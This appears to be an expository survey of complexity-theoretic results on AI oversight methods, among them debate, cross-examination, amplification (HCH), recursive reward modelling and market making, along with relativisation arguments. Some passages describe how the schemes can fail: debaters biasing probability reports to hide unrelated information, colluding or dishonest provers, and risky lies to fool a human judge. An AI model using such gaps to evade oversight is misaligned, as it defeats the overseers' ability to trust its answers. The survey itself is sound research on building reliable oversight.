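Work on competing teams also suggests a higher bound. Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk's *Competition Adds Complexity* (2007) studies teams whose members each see only part of the situation. Deciding whether a single cooperating team can expect a positive reward is as hard as any problem in NEXP. With two opposing teams, it is as hard as any problem in $\mathrm{NEXP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ (NEXP with an oracle for NP). Under the full debate rules, each side can question the other's copies, so both commit to huge tables. This resembles the case of two teams, but the paper's games are not debates, so the theorem doesn't settle what cross-examination can reach.

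The name can also mislead, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" differently in their 2026 paper. There it means that Bob points to a faulty gate in the judge's calculation, without anyone questioning saved copies.

### Optimal play without an equilibrium

The proof requires Bob to know which clause to name, and that depends on how Alice's copies would answer. He can't question them about exponentially many variables. Barnes and colleagues assume that he already knows, because he and Alice are copies of the same model. One reader objected that two copies working on separate puzzles would each spend their effort on their own puzzle and not know what the other had worked out. The reply was that the debaters could share activations (the numbers a model computes while running) as well as trained weights, which would make Alice and Bob two outputs of a single model.

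But when Alice can't keep secrets from Bob, it is hard for her to make her copies agree with one another without Bob predicting them. Barnes and colleagues thought that the resulting game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side could gain by switching. Their example was rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates must play the same move or lose and can't coordinate in secret.

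In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each player can safely choose at random. Teammates who choose at random separately match only a third of the time. If they both always play rock, they match every time, but both players on the other team can play paper, and then the first team should switch to scissors.

No other mixture fixes this. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and suppose one team's strategy is known. If its players sometimes mismatch, the other team can both play rock, both play paper or both play scissors. Averaged over these three options, the scores against matched moves cancel out and the other team gains from every mismatch, so at least one option has a positive expected score. If the players never mismatch, they must always play the same move, and another move beats it. Each team therefore always has a reply with a positive expected score, so in an equilibrium both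 teams would have to score above zero. This is impossible because one team's gain is the other's loss.

The ring of five has the same problem when Alice's claim is false. Bob can win almost every time if he knows how her copies will answer, but if Alice knows how often Bob picks each condition, she can put the violation at the one he picks least and win at least four times in five. Under any pair of strategies, at least one of them could do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium. (On a ring, Bob could find the violation by repeated halving if he were allowed to question copies before naming a condition, but this doesn't work for formulas in general.) When Alice's claim is true, there is an equilibrium, because she can answer from a satisfying assignment and nothing Bob does will matter.

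A shared secret would restore the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) explain that teammates who cannot talk to one another can still coordinate by feeding a shared signal, such as the time on a common clock, into a random number generator. Both would then play the same random move. But if Alice's copies had a signal that Bob couldn't see, they could move the violation to a random place in each debate. The NEXP proof would then fail, because Bob would find the violation only one time in five, and almost never in a ring of $2^{1000}+1$.

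Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to answer correctly. If no model is optimal, this condition holds automatically for every problem, and the method "reaches" every class without teaching a model anything. The NEXP claim needs some other meaning of "optimal".

One option is to let Alice fix her strategy first and Bob reply with full knowledge of it. The answer is then yes exactly when Alice has a strategy that beats every reply, and the proof on Succinct-SAT shows that this gives correct answers. But the theorem is then about a game in which Alice commits first, and someone would still have to design training that respects that order. Ordinary self-play, in which both sides adapt to each other, might instead cycle as the rock-paper-scissors teams do. Barnes and colleagues expected that the rule might cause strange or unstable behaviour in training.

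A weaker definition requires only that no single copy could improve the team's score by changing its answer alone. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, 2024) compares several notions of equilibrium for players who forget, including ones of this kind. Such an equilibrium exists even in the team version of rock-paper-scissors, where all four players choose at random. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one in general is PPAD-complete, even with two players on each team, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists.

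The wrong answer can also win. In a ring of four, alternation is possible and Alice's claim is true. Suppose all her copies answer by tossing coins, and Bob asks ten of them for each variable. The copies will almost certainly contradict one another, so Alice loses. No single copy can help by answering differently, because the others are still random. The debaters are therefore playing optimally under this definition, but the false answer wins, so the NEXP claim fails.

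The PSPACE result is much less sensitive to such choices. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) lists several changes to games in which both players see everything, such as replacing one player with coin tosses or having the referee read only a few bits. The games still correspond to PSPACE. She knew of no complexity class that matched games with hidden information so robustly.

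Even where optimal play exists, it may not determine what the debaters say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a version of cross-examination in which one debater reports the probability of each successive bit of a computation. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these reports, so the debater can bias them slightly and still win. These biases can carry information about something unrelated to the question, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

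## Amplification, reward modelling and market making: EXP, and all decidable problems with pointers

Amplification trains a model on answers that a human puts together from the model's own replies to subquestions. Any improvement in those replies therefore improves the answers the model trains on next.

Hubinger states this training goal as a formula in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, posted on 16 July 2020. Let $H(q,M)$ be the answer the human gives to question *q* when free to consult the model *M*. Imitative amplification trains *M* to predict that answer, with the loss

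$$L_M = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\big[\log M(H(q,M) \mid q)\big],$$

where $M(a \mid q)$ is the probability that *M* gives to answer *a*, and the distribution *Q* gives every question some chance of coming up. The loss is zero only if *M* puts all its probability on the human's answer to every question. As long as some model can achieve this, the optimal models are exactly those with

$$M(q) = H(q,M) \quad \text{for all } q.$$

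*M* appears on both sides of this equation. On the right, we can replace each consultation of *M* with a human who may also consult *M*, then replace that human's consultations in the same way, and so on. This produces an imaginary tree of humans called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). An optimal model answers as this tree would.

The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose that the judge, when asked for 100 + 100, asks the model for 2 × 100 and copies the reply, and when asked for 2 × 100, asks the model for 100 + 100 and copies the reply. A model that answers 150 to both questions satisfies the equation, as does one that answers 200. Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to be right, so the judge needs a strategy that reduces each question to simpler ones until the judge can answer without help.

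In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answers instead of supplying answers to copy. For the proofs, the human computes $H(q,M)$ as before and scores the model's answer as $-d(M(q), H(q,M))$, where *d* is the distance between two answers. The best possible score is zero, and a model gets it on every question exactly when $M(q) = H(q,M)$ for every *q*, so the optimal models are the same as when the model copies the human's answers. The only extra requirement is that the human can compute the distance in polynomial time, so both answers must be short.

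### Reward modelling, with and without recursion

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the feedback, and the agent trains to get a high predicted reward. This fails when the user can't evaluate the behaviour. In the recursive version, the user trains a first agent $A_1$ in the ordinary way, then evaluates each later agent $A_k$ with help from $A_{k-1}$.

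Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. The user must make sure the helpers cover every aspect of the result, because training may change a neglected aspect in any way.

Hubinger credits Leike and colleagues with a proof that recursive reward modelling reaches NP. In fact they compare NP with reward modelling *without* recursion, and they call the comparison an analogy. The agent proposes a behaviour *x* and the user checks it, just as a polynomial-time program checks a proposed route through a graph. Each level of recursion then adds a quantifier. With two levels, the goal becomes

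$$\exists x \; \forall y: \; \varphi(x,y).$$

For example, $A_2$ might propose a plan *x* while $A_1$ tries to name its worst weakness *y*, and the user approves the plan only if it survives the criticism. With *k* levels, the analogy gives $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}$, the class that a debate of *k* statements reaches. If the number of levels can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the analogy gives PSPACE.

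Leike and colleagues also noted that almost every formal statement that interests mathematicians needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers, and took this to suggest that their method could cover a very general range of tasks. But those quantifiers range over numbers of any size, while a polynomial-time user can read only short ones, so the remark doesn't support placing the method above PSPACE.

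Hubinger's proof uses a simplified version of the method. Each episode consists of a single action, the reward model predicts the human's score perfectly, and one model is both the agent and the assistant. The human scores an action by how close it is to $H(q,M)$, and this reproduces approval-based amplification. (The post leaves out the minus sign in front of the distance, without which the worst answer would earn the most.)

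Leike and colleagues allow for this by saying that the agents may be copies of one another, but it changes how deep the recursion can go. When the agents train in sequence, *k* levels of help require *k* rounds of training. With polynomially many rounds, the method would stay within PSPACE, as any recursion of polynomial depth does. A single model that helps the human judge its own answers has no fixed number of levels.

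### Passing the whole tape from call to call

Hubinger's first proof placed all three methods at PSPACE. Since they share optimal models, it is enough to prove this for imitative amplification. The human's strategy is to simulate a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a program. The machine has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head over one cell, and an internal state from a finite list. At each step it reads the symbol under the head. A fixed table of rules then gives the symbol to write there, the next state, and whether the head moves left or right.

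Take any problem in PSPACE and a machine that decides it using polynomially many cells. The human follows two rules.

1. Given the original question, write down the machine's starting snapshot (its state, its head position and the whole tape), ask the model how a run from that snapshot ends, and copy the reply.
2. Given a snapshot, work out one step of the machine. If the machine accepts or rejects, report the result. Otherwise, ask the model about the new snapshot and copy the reply.

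In the imaginary tree, this produces a single chain of humans. Each one carries out one step and passes a snapshot of the machine to the next. The last one sees the machine halt, and the result goes back up the chain unchanged. The chain can be exponentially long, because a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps. But each human does only polynomial work, because the snapshot has polynomial size.

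A machine that runs for exponential time may fill exponentially many cells. Its snapshot would be too long for a polynomial-time human to copy, so this strategy reaches only PSPACE.

### Asking about one cell at a time

A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sketched a better strategy in a reply. The human asks questions such as "Does cell *x* hold *y* at time *t*?" instead of ever sending the tape. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification. He wrote a correction, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, with some help from Sam Eisenstat and published it on 22 July.

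The strategy works because a Turing machine changes its tape only at the head, which moves one cell at a time. What is in cell *j* after step *i* therefore depends only on what was in cells *j* − 1, *j* and *j* + 1 one step earlier, whether the head was over any of them and, if so, the machine's state.

Here is a small machine that checks whether a row of bits contains an even number of 1s. It starts at the left in state E ("even so far"), moves right at every step, and switches between E and O ("odd so far") whenever it reads a 1. When it reaches a blank cell, it accepts in state E and rejects in state O. The letter in brackets marks the head's position and the machine's state.

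| Step | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (E) | 1 | 0 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (O) | 0 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (E) | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | blank (E) |

Suppose the human has to say what is in cell 2 at step 2. In the model's output for step 1, cell 1 holds a 1 with the head over it in state O, cell 2 holds a 0, and cell 3 is blank. When the machine reads a 1 in state O, it switches to state E and moves the head one cell to the right. The human therefore answers "0, with the head here in state E" without seeing the rest of the tape.

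For a general problem in EXP, the human's strategy has three rules.

1. Given the original question, work out an upper limit *T* on the machine's running time. Ask what is in cell 0 at step *T*, and accept or reject accordingly. (This assumes that the machine returns to cell 0 before it halts and then stays there, which its programmer can arrange.)
2. Given cell *j* and a step *i* greater than zero, ask about that cell and its neighbours at step *i* − 1, then apply the machine's rules.
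3. Given cell *j* and step 0, read the answer off the original question, which is written on the tape at the start. Any other cell is blank.

Hubinger numbers the cells from the head's current position, so his human can ask for the machine's state at step *T* directly. He also starts the machine on a blank tape, which would leave it nothing to read, but writing the question on the tape at step 0 fixes this.

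A machine that runs for $2^{20}$ steps may write on about a million cells. Under the first strategy, each human in the chain might have to copy a million symbols. Under the second, a human receives the original question with a step number and a cell number of about 20 bits each, asks three questions of the same size, and looks up one rule. If the machine ran for $2^{100}$ steps, the two numbers would take about 100 bits each, while the tape might hold $10^{30}$ symbols.

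In the full tree of humans, each asks up to three others, through about a million levels, so the number of humans at the bottom has roughly 500,000 digits. But most of them answer a question that someone else has also received, because there are only about $2^{40}$, or a trillion, different pairs of step and cell. An optimal model has one answer for each pair.

By the same count, weak HCH can't go beyond EXP as long as the judge's questions never lead back to themselves. If messages have polynomial length, there are at most exponentially many questions, so a program can answer each needed question once, store the answer, and finish in exponential time.

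### The effect of recursion depth

Irving and colleagues assumed that the recursion in amplification has polynomial depth when they called amplification and debate roughly equivalent. The recursion is a million levels deep in the example above and can be exponentially deep in general, but the debates that reach PSPACE have only polynomially many moves.

Suppose debates could also be that long. Alice claims that cell 0 shows the accepting state at step $2^{20}$. She supports this by stating what that cell and its neighbours held one step earlier, and Bob picks the statement he says is false. Alice supports that statement in the same way, and they continue back to step 0, where the judge compares the disputed cell with the original question. If Alice's statements break the machine's rules, Bob points this out and the judge checks that one round.

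As in the halving debate, Bob can always pick a false statement if the claim is false, so he wins at step 0 at the latest, while Alice can tell the truth throughout if the claim is true. The judge reads only one of the debate's million rounds. This debate decides any problem in EXP.

The halving trick from the PSPACE proof can't shorten it, because the snapshots are too long to write down. Alice can state the contents of a few cells, but these determine only a few cells one step later.

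Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved a general version of this in 1981, for the alternating machines mentioned earlier. At some steps of such a machine, one successful choice is enough, as with Alice's moves, and at others every choice must succeed, as with Bob's. These machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when limited to polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when limited to polynomial memory but given unlimited time. Hubinger's posts don't use this theorem. Together, the theorem and the two proofs above suggest the following comparison of oversight methods, which neither he nor Irving and colleagues state.

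| Length allowed | Debate | Amplification without pointers or circular questions |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many moves or levels | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Exponentially many moves or levels, each using short messages | EXP | EXP |

Debate and weak HCH rank differently because debate has the limit in the first row and weak HCH has the limit in the second. Debate's place at PSPACE and weak HCH's at EXP give no reason to think that asking subquestions is more powerful than arguing. Before comparing two methods by their class, one should check that both have the same limits on message length and on the number of moves or levels.

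There is a practical reason for treating debate and amplification differently. A debate gives no training signal until someone wins, so a million-move debate has to be played to the end to produce one verdict. In amplification, a single training example consists of one human, one question and a few replies, however deep the recursion goes. The human doesn't have to wait for the lower levels because the model has already learned to give the answers they would produce.

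But the top answer still depends on the levels below. If a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of making a mistake at each link, a chain of $2^{20}$ links has about a 35% chance of containing no mistakes. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could dampen them, for example by using several agents together or training agents to look for errors. This question doesn't arise in the placement at EXP, which assumes that the model is optimal on every question.

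### Market making

Hubinger introduced market making in *AI safety via market making*, an earlier post from 2020. *M* is the model that predicts the human's final belief, and *Adv* is the model that argues. A training run on a yes-or-no question goes as follows.

1. *M* states the probability $p_t$ that the human will end up answering yes, given the arguments so far.
2. *Adv* adds an argument, and *M* updates its prediction to $p_{t+1}$.
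3. The two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing or the run reaches a set limit.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability $p^*$.

The losses at each step are

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Adv},t} = -\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

*M* does best by predicting the human's final belief from the start, and *Adv* does best by causing the largest possible change. After training, the developers keep *M* and discard *Adv*. For questions with more than two possible answers, *M* predicts a distribution over the answers the human might write.

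The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a statement turns out to be true. Suppose "yes" shares cost 40 cents, and a trader with $10 knows an argument that will raise the probability to 70%. The trader can buy 25 shares and gain $7.50 when their value rises to $17.50. If the argument would lower the probability to 10% instead, the trader can buy "no" shares at 60 cents and gain $5. Either way, the profit grows with the size of the change. A stable price therefore suggests that no available argument would move it, even if nobody has made those arguments.

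Hubinger requires each model to optimize only its loss at the current step. Otherwise *Adv* could release its information a little at a time and collect a reward for every small change. A market is unexploitable if no argument from *Adv* would move the human's answer away from *M*'s prediction. This is what "optimal" means in the complexity proofs, where *Adv* makes only one argument before the human answers.

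The name "market making" also covers other designs. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a market in which a market maker posts prices and language models trade on their own beliefs, so the price reflects what the models collectively believe. In Hubinger's version, the price predicts what a human will believe, and his proofs depend on which arguments that human chooses to accept.

A reader of Hubinger's market making post argued that *M* can at best predict what a human would think after reading a limited number of arguments without trusting their source. That limit would make market making seem weaker than debate, where the hope is that a short transcript stands in for an exponentially large tree of arguments. Hubinger responded by letting *Adv* cite *M*'s predictions on other questions.

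He illustrated this with a human who can only add two numbers at a time. Suppose the question is the sum of 3, 5, 8 and 2. *Adv* can argue that the total is 18 because *M* predicts 8 for the first pair and 10 for the second, and the human can check that 8 + 10 = 18. If *M* predicts 17 for the total, this argument changes the human's answer and *Adv* profits. If *M* predicts 9 for the first pair, the argument will give the wrong total, but *Adv* can profit on the smaller question by pointing out that 3 + 5 = 8. In an unexploitable market, *M* must be right about the single numbers, therefore about the pairs, and therefore about the total.

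To reach EXP, the human uses the same questions about cells and steps as in amplification, and listens only to arguments of three kinds.

1. "At step 0, cell *j* holds this symbol, because that is what the original question puts there."
2. "At step *i*, cell *j* holds this symbol, because *M* predicts these contents for the cell and its neighbours at step *i* − 1, and the machine's rules turn them into this symbol."
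3. "The answer to the original question is yes (or no), because *M* predicts that at step *i* the machine is in its accepting (or rejecting) state."

The human can check any of these arguments by asking *M* for the predictions the argument cites and applying one of the machine's rules. At step 0, the only acceptable argument is the true one, so *M* must predict the truth or lose to that argument. Once *M* is right about every cell at step *i* − 1, the only acceptable arguments about step *i* are also true, and so on up to the step where the machine halts. *Adv* then gets no reward because every prediction is correct, but training still needs *Adv* to rule out incorrect predictions.

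In amplification, the human has to work out how long the machine might run. Here, *Adv* can name the step at which the machine halts. For a problem in EXP, the machine halts after at most exponentially many steps, so the step number is short enough for the human to read. If a question contains a number too long to read, the human returns an empty answer.

Hubinger's proof doesn't specify what the human concludes when *Adv* offers no acceptable argument. *Adv* is rewarded for any change, so if *M* correctly predicts "yes" and the human answers "don't know" after silence, *Adv* can earn reward by saying nothing. But if *M* switches to predicting "don't know", *Adv* can earn reward by giving the true argument, so no prediction is stable. The human could fix this by adopting *M*'s current prediction whenever *Adv* offers nothing acceptable. *Adv* would then earn nothing by staying silent, but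 could still correct a wrong prediction with a true argument.

The human must also refuse circular arguments, as in amplification. In the discussion of the market making post, a reader gave an example in which *Adv* defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends "2 + 5 = 8" by citing a prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Each inference is algebraically valid, but both statements are false. For a Turing machine, allowing arguments to cite only earlier steps of the computation prevents this circularity. The same reader doubted that people could generally tell which of two claims is simpler outside such computational cases.

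### Pointers

Numbering the steps and cells works only while the numbers are short. Section 1's example of a problem in R allowed a program of length *n* to run for $2^{2^{2^n}}$ steps. Even when *n* is 6, writing down one of the later step numbers would take about $2^{64}$ bits. Strong HCH avoids this by using pointers to text that can itself contain pointers.

Hubinger returns to the first strategy, in which each human passes on a complete snapshot of the machine, but the snapshot now has only four parts: the machine's state, the symbol under the head, a pointer to the tape on the left, and a pointer to the tape on the right. Each pointer leads to a note that contains the nearest symbol and a pointer to the rest of the tape on that side.

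Suppose the machine writes a 1 and moves right. The human writes a new note, "1, then the old left side", and uses its name as the new left pointer. Then the human opens the right pointer. The symbol in that note is now under the head, and the pointer in it becomes the new right pointer. This takes the same short time whether the tape holds ten symbols or $10^{30}$. The human's only other task is to copy the original question.

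We can prove that an optimal model answers correctly by induction on the number of steps left until the machine halts. If one step is left, the human carries it out and reports whether the machine accepts or rejects, and the model must match that report. Assume the model is right about every snapshot with *k* steps left. Given a snapshot with *k* + 1 steps left, the human carries out one step and asks the model about the resulting snapshot, which has *k* steps left. The reply is correct by assumption, the human copies it, and the model must match the human.

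For any problem in R, the machine that decides it has a finite number of steps left from every starting snapshot. The induction therefore covers every such snapshot, and strong HCH reaches all of R. Conversely, if the judge's questions always come to an end, a program could carry out the recursion itself, so such strategies can't go beyond R.

For market making, the human listens to two kinds of argument about a snapshot: "The answer is yes because the next step reaches the accepting state" and "The answer is yes because the next step leads to this new snapshot, and *M* predicts yes for that one." Each has a version for no. By the same induction, *M* must be right about every snapshot from which the machine halts. For the original question, *Adv* cites *M*'s prediction for the starting snapshot.

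Amplification trains the model in the same way with or without pointers. The complexity class it reaches depends on how the humans refer to the tape, as the machine that runs for $2^{20}$ steps illustrates.

| How a human refers to the tape | Length of the reference for this machine | Questions each human asks | Class reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all of it | Up to about a million symbols | One | PSPACE |
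| Gives a step number and a cell number | About 40 bits | Up to three | EXP |
| Gives pointers to the left and right sides | Two short names | One | R |

Pointers require someone to store text of any length and to make sure nobody changes what a pointer refers to. They also demand more of the model. Two snapshots can look identical until someone has opened a trillion notes, and the difference may still decide whether the machine accepts. An optimal model has to answer both correctly, though no human in the chain reads that far. Hubinger's list includes versions of amplification and market making with pointers but no such version of debate, so debate's place at PSPACE doesn't show what class debate could reach with them.

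The induction fails for a machine that never halts, because there is no last snapshot and each human copies the model's reply about the next one. A model that always answers "accepts" gives the same answer as every human who consults it, and so does one that always answers "rejects". Both are optimal, so this strategy can't solve the halting problem.

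## Which results survive when the judge is a human

The proofs so far replace the judge with a program, whose instructions can be read and rewritten. A person can say whether a paragraph in a contract is misleading, but nobody can write that judgement out as a formula. A proof that depends on rewriting the judge's task may therefore not apply to human judges.

Suppose that the judge and the debaters can all query an oracle *O* that stands for human judgement. (In Hubinger's definition the oracle was the model under training.) The right answer to a question may then depend on *O*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract that is correct only if a person would approve every passage. $\mathrm{PSPACE}^O$ is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and queries to *O*, and a result relativises if it holds for every *O*. In June 2025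 Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

### One model and a judge who tosses coins

The rule matters because a single model can also reach PSPACE if the judge tosses coins and questions it for polynomially many rounds. Theorists call the model a prover and the judge a verifier, and IP is the class of problems they can settle this way. Under the definition in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992), an honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability above 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability 1/3 or more. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, so by class alone, one prover does as well as two debaters, and it needs no honest opponent.

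The proof turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all four settings of *x* and *y*, when it is true for only three. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* or *y*" becomes the polynomial $p(x,y) = x + y - xy$, and the claim is that its four values add up to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The verifier asks for the sum $p(x,0) + p(x,1)$ as a polynomial in *x*. The truth is $x+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send something else, such as $2x+1$.
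2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. The prover's polynomial gives 75 there, so the prover must now defend the claim that $p(37,0) + p(37,1) = 75$. The true sum is 38.
3. The verifier asks for $p(37,y)$ as a polynomial in *y*. The truth is $37-36y$, which again has the wrong sum, so the prover sends $37+y$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 52. The prover's polynomial gives 89. The verifier works out $p(37,52)$ directly, gets 84, and rejects the claim.

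Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie goes undetected at each random choice with probability at most 1/101. A longer formula needs more rounds and a larger prime. Formulas with "for all" and "there exists" also need an extra step to keep the polynomials short.

The last step fails if the formula contains a question to a person. Suppose *x* chooses between two hotels, *y* chooses between two flights, and the formula asks whether a certain traveller would accept the trip. The traveller can judge the four possible trips, but the point (37, 52) doesn't correspond to any of them. A polynomial passes through the four verdicts, but its value at (37, 52) depends on all of them. With 100 yes-or-no choices, the value would depend on $2^{100}$ verdicts. A powerful prover could still calculate it, but the verifier couldn't check it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*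 (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem does survive if the oracle also answers questions about points like (37, 52) consistently.

Chang and colleagues showed that no proof of IP = PSPACE, even one that avoids polynomials, can work for every oracle. If a coin toss settles each of the oracle's answers, IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE relative to that oracle with probability 1. Their example is the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of *n*-bit strings. A program with polynomial memory can solve it by going through the strings one by one and counting. For the traveller, the question would be whether the number of acceptable trips among $2^{100}$ is odd.

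Suppose the number is odd, and a prover convinces the verifier of this with probability above 2/3. The verifier has time to ask about only a tiny fraction of the trips, so there is some trip it asks about with probability below 1/3. Reversing the traveller's verdict on that trip makes the number even. If the prover carries on as before, it still succeeds in every run where it would have succeeded and the verifier doesn't ask about that trip, which happens with probability above 1/3. The verifier therefore fails in one of the two cases. Chang and colleagues pair up the oracles in this way and find that, for long enough strings, any given verifier fails on at least a third of the oracles. Since this happens at infinitely many lengths, the chance that the verifier never fails is zero.

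### Why the second debater helps

The prime-counting debate easily settles the same question when trips replace numbers. After 100 rounds of halving, Alice and Bob have narrowed their dispute to a single trip, and the judge asks the traveller about it.

The general proof survives for the same reason. Alice and Bob choose zeros and ones, so the oracle can answer any question the judge finally puts to it. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) records that debate equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, provided the judge may read polynomially many bits and the query counts towards the program's memory.

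They also found that if the judge may read only about $n^k$ bits, with the same *k* for every problem, debate falls short of PSPACE with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, and even misses some problems in NP. Their counterexample uses strings of $n^{2k}$ bits, and the judge can't read enough of them to know what to ask. This limit affects the saving described earlier, where Bob names one faulty gate and the judge reads only three of its bits. That saving relies on a gate having only two inputs, whereas the judge may have to read all of a question to a person.

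Bob also has to choose his challenges rather than make them at random. Without oracles, the game still reaches PSPACE if coin tosses replace one player. But Russell and Sundaram show that, relative to any oracle, this version has exactly the power of an interactive proof with a single prover, which is less than PSPACE for a random oracle. Random challenges work when polynomials spread a lie over many points, but otherwise an opponent has to look for the false half.

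Hubinger's 2020 posts don't discuss oracles of this kind, but his placements mostly hold when one is added. In each of his strategies the judge checks one small step of a computation, and if that step is a question to a person, the judge can ask it. The question has to be short enough for the judge to read, which excludes programs that ask the oracle exponentially long questions. With that restriction, relativisation doesn't change the order of his list, but it does rule out competing methods that would reach the same classes under weaker assumptions about the models.

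### The 2025 comparison

Irving and Marshall set out these competing methods in a table, reproduced here in slightly different words.

| Class | Enough for ordinary problems | Enough relative to any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, possibly malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate, possibly colluding | Two competing provers who can query each other |
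| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into a store of any size |

For ordinary problems, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. The verifier questions two provers separately and compares their answers. This makes it hard for them to invent an exponentially long proof as they go along, much as saved copies do in cross-examination. But there is no Bob to point to the faulty clause, and in the ring of $2^{1000}+1$ variables, a judge who checked conditions at random would almost never find the one that fails. Babai, Fortnow and Lund avoid this problem by encoding the whole assignment as a polynomial, so that a single violation shows up in most of the points the verifier might test. This encoding fails relative to a random oracle, just as it does for a single prover.

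Cross-examination avoids the encoding because Bob names the violation. Irving and Marshall acknowledge that it makes a much stronger assumption about the models than MIP does. MIP works even if the provers agree on their lies beforehand, but cross-examination requires the models to play a zero-sum game optimally, which raises the equilibrium problems described earlier.

For ordinary problems, the 2020 theorem MIP* = RE reaches RE by letting the separated provers also share any number of entangled quantum bits. Its proof also uses polynomials and does not relativise. The proposed replacement lets competing provers commit to a table of any size, share pointers into it, and move a pointer to a neighbouring entry in a way the judge can check.

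Irving and Marshall describe RE as everything a Turing machine can resolve if time and memory don't matter. That describes R, the class Hubinger lists for methods with pointers. RE also includes the halting problem, where Hubinger's induction fails.

A table could let debate go further and decide the halting problem. Irving and Marshall give no proof, but the argument would go roughly like this. Alice claims that a program halts and commits to a finite table that records the whole run. If the program halts, she can give the true record, and Bob will find no error. If it never halts, any finite table that ends in a halt must break the program's rules somewhere, and Bob can point to the place. However, while a very slow program could serve as an optimal model for a problem in R, no program can do so for the halting problem, because choosing which claim to defend would require deciding whether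 the program in question halts.

One reader worried that a dishonest prover could keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial, while the provers do unbounded work in the background. The post calls the pointer scheme "very silly" because no computer has unlimited internal storage.

### A filter and its limits

Irving had already written in 2022 that interactive proof schemes are interesting only if they relativise. He expected to find more obstacles of this sort and doubted that "market making = R" was the right theorem after accounting for them, though he had no formal model to support that doubt.

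One reason he gave was that the existing formal version of market making ignores a practical limit on available human data. A version that included the limit might reach a smaller class and tell us more about the method, which he still found interesting. He also noted that the polynomial-time judge leaves out a kind of human error. A debater who is losing may try a risky lie, since a person will sometimes fall for it. A deterministic program always responds to the same lie in the same way, so this gamble doesn't exist in the model.

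The 2025 post presents the test as a heuristic and doesn't define "non-relativising result" exactly. Somebody might find a useful exception, which the post's authors would welcome because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. The test applies only where the verifier is something like a human. If a program can do the checking, other methods are available, such as training models to prove their own answers in an existing proof system. Passing the test is also not sufficient, because an oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition and its limits, but modelling the limits of a machine's intuition takes a second oracle.

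The impossibility results are limited because people don't answer at random. Before 1990, some theorists hoped that whatever held relative to a random oracle would also hold for ordinary problems. Goldreich (2003), one of Chang's co-authors, describes their result as a "dramatic refutation" of that idea. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that one prover can't help with any question about human judgement. The theorem rules out a method that works whatever the black box contains, but a method that assumes something about the person, or about how the answer depends on the person, may still work.

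### Bringing back the single prover

Chen and colleagues use a single prover instead. They object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, and that one of them has to be truthful. They knew that a single prover could not replace debate in general, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved this in 2025. For example, if the question is whether a million human verdicts include an odd number of yeses, one wrong verdict changes the answer, so the verifier would have to check them all.

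The theorems also use a different notion of success from Hubinger's. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the aim is for the verifier to use much less time and ask far fewer questions than the full computation would require. Given enough time, the verifier could do the whole computation alone. These problems are in P with an oracle, so the theorems don't restore the single prover to PSPACE in the ranking.

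Their first setting is robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (Later questions that depend on a changed answer are recomputed.) Chen and colleagues consider this a natural assumption for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of verdicts doesn't mean much.

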